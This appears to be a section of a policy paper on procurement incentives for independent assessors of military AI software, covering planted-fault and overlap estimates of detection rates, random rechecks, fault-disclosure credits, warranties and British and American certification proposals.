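### Measuring an assessor with planted faults

A buyer can estimate that share by planting faults. Suppose government engineers plant 10 faults in a copy of the camera software, for example by retraining it without pictures of fuel tankers. The assessor does not know which faults they planted. It finds 6 of them, a detection rate of 60%, along with 12 real faults. If it finds real faults at the same rate, then:

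real faults ≈ 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

About 8 real faults therefore remain undiscovered.

With only ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real faults between 14 and 46. If the assessor found 60 of 100 planted faults, the range for real faults would narrow to between 17 and 24.

The estimate also assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Engineers tend to plant faults they can imagine, which an assessor can probably imagine too. If the assessor finds 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of the real ones, the camera has 40 real faults rather than the estimated 20. Engineers could reduce this problem by copying faults that appeared in earlier products during use.

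An assessor could cheat by comparing the altered copy with the vendor's released version, or by getting the list from someone who knows it. The engineers should therefore hide the list from the vendor. The program office must also make sure nobody fields the altered copy. The military needs the right to modify the model, which ordinary commercial licenses may not give.

### Measuring assessors by their overlap

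Two assessors can provide a similar estimate without planted faults. Suppose one finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second assessor found half of the first one's faults. If it found half of all the faults, its 10 findings imply a total of 20:

real faults ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The two lists contain 16 different faults out of an estimated 20, so about 4 remain to be found. The first assessor found an estimated 60% of the faults and the second found 50%.

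This method requires the assessors to search independently. If both start with the same obvious scenes, they will find more of the same faults. With 8 faults in common, the estimate would fall to 15, and the army would think that only one fault remained. If neither has footage of snow, 10 further faults that appear only in snow would not change the estimate. Assessors who specialize make the estimate too high. If one concentrates on haze and the other on deliberate attacks, they might have only 2 faults in common, and the estimate would rise to 60.

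AI tools could make independence harder. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that auditors who use the same AI model tend to miss the same faults. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. A buyer who wants an overlap estimate should therefore check that the assessors use different models and pictures, and should keep them from exchanging lists of findings, because two assessors who secretly did so would both look more thorough than they were.

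Buyers could consider detection rates when choosing future assessors. In Britain, public contracts worth more than £5 million generally must include performance indicators, and a detection rate could be one of them.

### Competing teams and rechecks

If a rival team is testing the same camera, it may report a fault that the first assessor hides. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of finding the fault and the chance of exposure in the field is still 10%. The overall chance of exposure, *q*, is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. With £2 million at stake, the expected loss from a false pass rises from £200,000 to £1.1 million. A bonus for the team with the more serious verified findings would also reward thoroughness.

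In this design, the buyer chooses both teams and sees both reports. Credit rating agencies were chosen by issuers, who could reward leniency, so the evidence that a third competitor may have made ratings more lenient does not count against the design. Two teams cost about twice as much as one, so a buyer might reserve them for systems that could kill someone. The teams could also agree to report the same few faults and share the bonus, which is easier in a market with few cleared firms.

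Rechecking a random sample is cheaper. If a government laboratory repeats 1 assessment in 5 and detects 90% of the false passes it rechecks, *q* rises from 10% to about 26%, and the expected loss becomes £524,000. The assessor with £300,000 at stake would then do better to be honest. Rechecking about 1 assessment in 16 would be enough for that.

That result depends on the assessor having £2 million to lose. A firm that could close and reopen under another name has much less to lose, so the military would need to bar individuals as well as companies. The laboratory must also choose the sample after the assessor has submitted its report, because otherwise the assessor could take care only with the work it expects someone to repeat.

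### A record of every test

Disclosing all test results would make assessor shopping far less useful. In the earlier example, a camera that passed at least one of three tests had a 21% chance of being bad. If the army learns that the camera passed one test and failed two, that chance is 90%.

For these rules to work, vendors and assessors would have to register each test before it began and record the outcome even if they abandoned it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the tester left out, with a reason for each exclusion. They stress that an authentic record can still mislead. For example, if a test has 10,000 frames, a signed log of the first 1,000 doesn't show what happened in the rest.

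Vendors could still run the assessor's software privately and register a formal test only when they expected to pass. Private testing is partly useful because it lets vendors fix faults early. But it does harm when the practice images resemble those in the real test, which is a reason to keep an independent dataset secret.

An American program office could require bidders to list every outside assessment of a product, and a knowingly false answer could expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets buyers exclude suppliers that give misleading information. Neither rule helps much if nobody looks for missing reports, so the military could require assessors to send it a copy of every report as a condition of staying on the approved list.

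### Limits on an assessor's other business

A buyer could bar an assessor from selling training data or advice to a vendor for several years before and after testing the vendor's product. The three-year bar in CMMC covers only earlier advice, but this ban has to cover later sales too. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

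The buyer could also cap the share of an assessor's income that comes from any one vendor. An assessor could evade the cap by selling through a sister company, so the rule should cover the whole corporate group. American officials can already write such terms into ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements. British buyers must identify conflicts of interest and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

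The assessors then need oversight too. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of qualified assessors, regular checks of their skills, peer review, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It also recommends that overseers publish disciplinary outcomes, which would raise *L* because other clients would learn about a false pass. Brundage and colleagues favor a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. For secret military work, the register could show that an assessor had been removed without identifying the system involved.

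### Credit for vendors that disclose faults

Vendors often know about weaknesses that an assessor would take weeks to find. Suppose the camera's vendor knows of a weakness in haze that would cost £200,000 to repair. If it says nothing, an assessor with a 60% detection rate may find the fault anyway, and the vendor would then pay for the repair plus a penalty. Disclosure is cheaper on average if:

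0.6 × (£200,000 + penalty) > £200,000

The penalty therefore has to exceed about £133,000. If the army pays to repair faults that the vendor discloses before the test, even a small penalty is enough. The army could also give bidders credit for precise disclosures when it compares their products.

A vendor could exploit the credit by listing every weakness it can imagine. A warning that performance "may vary in adverse conditions" is almost useless, so a disclosure should count only if a tester can reproduce the fault from it. Penalizing concealment is difficult because the military has to prove what the vendor knew. Contracts could require vendors to keep their internal test results and give the assessor access to them.

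The Pentagon already offers contractors confidential help in finding security flaws. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) describes a voluntary service that tests contractors' public websites, checks that repairs work and shares no data externally. An earlier one-year pilot involved 41 small and medium-sized companies, according to PubKGroup's *Defense Completes First Year-Long Contractor Bug-Hunting Session*. Confidentiality evidently attracts some volunteers, but they may be the companies with the least to hide.

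The Senate bill on large AI contractors would make reporting mandatory. Vincent reports that the bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue reporting rules. Disclosure credit could complement those rules by giving companies a reason to look for faults before a reporting deadline applies.

### Repairs, updates and warranties

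A program office has less reason to fear a bad result if it has already set aside money and time for repairs. It might hold back 10% of the camera's budget and leave eight weeks between the test and delivery. Without this reserve, a serious finding forces the manager to ask for more money or miss a deadline, and either may damage the manager's career.

A vendor could exploit a generous repair reserve by leaving known faults in the product and charging to remove them. The army should therefore pay to fix unexpected faults and those the vendor disclosed early, while the vendor pays for failures it concealed. American budget law makes reserves harder to keep because most defense funds expire after a set period, which gives managers a reason to spend the money on something else.

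A buyer that requires retesting after updates needs a rule for which updates count. If the buyer exempts routine updates, a vendor could avoid retesting by splitting a large change into small ones. Small risks also accumulate. If each monthly update has an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, a year of updates has a 46% chance of introducing at least one. The buyer could compare each new version with the last one an assessor fully tested, rather than the previous month's, and retest some routine updates at random. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit finding should lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold.

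A warranty makes the vendor pay if the product performs worse in use than the vendor promised. Suppose the army checks 300 independent vehicles from mission footage each month, and the vendor owes a refund if the camera misses 8 or more. A camera with a miss rate exactly at the 1% limit would trigger a refund in about 1 month in 90, and one with a 3% miss rate in about 2 months in 3.

Vendors would add the expected cost of refunds to their prices and try to exclude failures caused by enemy action or unfamiliar terrain. American and British contracts can already include warranties. Congress made them compulsory for major weapons in the 1980s but repealed the requirement in 1997, after auditors found that the military recovered little of what it paid for them. Warranties may work better for AI because a vendor can repair every copy with a single update, but only if the army measures performance.

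### An approving official without a deadline

All these rules produce better evidence, but an official under schedule pressure can still ignore it. A government could assign the decision to accept a system to an official whose pay and promotion do not depend on delivery. That official should have an incentive to be prompt as well as careful, since someone held responsible only for failures can avoid blame by refusing everything. One solution is to set a fixed time limit for the decision and let a senior commander override a refusal by signing a written explanation.

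The United States has part of this system for major weapons. Its operational test director must report to Congress before full-scale production begins, but cannot veto the purchase. Britain went further with aircraft safety after a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people aboard. In 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the officials who buy and operate aircraft. No equivalent body approves military AI in general.

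A January 2026 memorandum from the secretary of war states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), it also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a department rule on random assignment or rechecks whenever the rule delayed an important project. Only Congress could protect such a rule more firmly, by putting it in statute.

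### The CSIS proposals for Britain

In September 2026 CSIS proposed changes to British procurement that would put several of these ideas into practice. The Ministry of Defence's separate assurance contracts would cover testing, model validation and monitoring after deployment. The Defence AI Centre would specify the work and act as technical buyer.

The center would also publish the minimum evidence required at each of the ministry's five levels of AI risk. This would make it harder for a program office to lower the standard after a bad result. It would also help buyers judge how much assurance they need, which people interviewed by Karner and colleagues said was unclear because risk levels are poorly defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also recommends standard safety thresholds in American procurement.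 Program offices could respond by understating a system's risk, so someone outside the program should set the level.

Contracts would state in advance what triggers a decision to retrain a model, such as declining performance, incident reports from operators or a major change in the environment. A named official, normally the organization's responsible AI senior officer, would decide. By contrast, Lugo and Davis found that American guidance on AI controls is scattered across supplementary documents, so program offices interpret it themselves. They recommend a dedicated route for AI within the Pentagon's process for buying software.

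CSIS would let routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating domain, get faster approval. New domains or designs would need fuller review. It would also protect a budget for monitoring and retraining from the start, because otherwise they become optional. Standard clauses would give the ministry specified rights over training data, model parameters and evaluation data, and require a neutral third party to hold copies in case the supplier failed or refused access. An assessor could benefit from the same rights.

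Much of this is compatible with existing British policy, which already calls for monitoring and for access to data and algorithms. But CSIS notes that the ministry's standard contract conditions date from an era of patents and technical drawings and do not cover an AI model's main components. Under the proposals, the Defence AI Centre would set thresholds, run the Model Arena and choose assurance work, and some of the firms it judged might also advise it. The brief does not propose random assignment or payment for finding failures, so a firm could still hope to win repeat business by pleasing the Centre.

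### Tiered certification in the United States

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, presented a different plan at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium in April 2026. The Pentagon wants to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, but approving software for its networks routinely takes three to six months. Courtney would match the length of the review to the danger:

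| Tier | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | 72 hours, with automated security scans and performance tests |
| 2 | Intelligence aids, logistics, predicting repairs | 15 days, building on another service's certification |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full assurance case, approved by a joint authority |

Each model would come with a standard package of documents covering the origins of the model and its data, the software it depends on, the government's legal rights and the results of deliberate attacks. Officials would review the most important AI projects every quarter and update every fielded system's assurance case each year.

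Matching effort to risk would leave more time for dangerous systems, but much would depend on how systems are assigned to tiers. The drone camera software belongs in the second tier if it marks vehicles for an analyst, but in the third if a weapon uses those marks to choose a target. A vendor could have the software certified for analysts and later, when offering it for use in a weapon, argue that it already had a certificate.

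The second tier could also encourage a form of assessor shopping. A vendor could approach the most lenient service first, leaving the others only 15 days to discover what it had missed. Common evidence standards and the right to repeat a few tests would help.

The chief digital and AI officer, whose job includes speeding up adoption, would chair the certification board. The board would lose its authority if it missed its own deadlines during the first 18 months. Courtney includes this rule to prevent a bottleneck, but it would punish the board only for slow decisions, not wrong ones. A second condition, based on how many planted faults the board's reviews detected, would balance the deadline rule. Courtney gives no cost estimate and acknowledges that the services would probably resist losing control of certification. The Pentagon could set up such a board under its own authority, though it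 would still have to follow the testing laws.

### Delay, trivial findings, leaks and fewer bidders

Every extra test takes time, and an army at war may be safer with an imperfect camera now than a better one next year. Automation can reduce the delay. In October 2026 the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to approve vendors' software faster, and it plans to add frontier AI models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). An AI tester could save weeks, but it should not use the same model as the product it tests.

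Payment for findings also attracts weak reports. In the Pentagon's 2016 pilot, only about 12% of reports described a valid flaw that was not a duplicate. AI has since made reports much easier to write. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A buyer can limit how many unverified reports each participant may file and pay much more for serious faults. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), which is more than the whole 2016 pilot cost.

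A list of failures would be valuable to an enemy, particularly if the military cannot fix them quickly. The military could restrict the list to cleared staff and publish only an assessor's detection rate. It could also start with trusted participants, as CDAO did when it opened a continuous bounty to invited researchers before a planned public phase. However, secrecy means fewer people search for faults.

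Vendors may also decide not to bid on military contracts. A £150,000 assessment adds 6% to a £2.5 million contract but 60% to one worth £250,000, so a flat charge would burden startups most. The common fund would spread that cost. Demands for data rights could deter larger companies that sell mostly to civilians, and Courtney accepts that his proposed clause would reduce the number of bidders. Large penalties for honest mistakes may also deter assessors. A buyer could reserve the harshest penalties for concealment and judge ordinary errors by an assessor's record over many tests.
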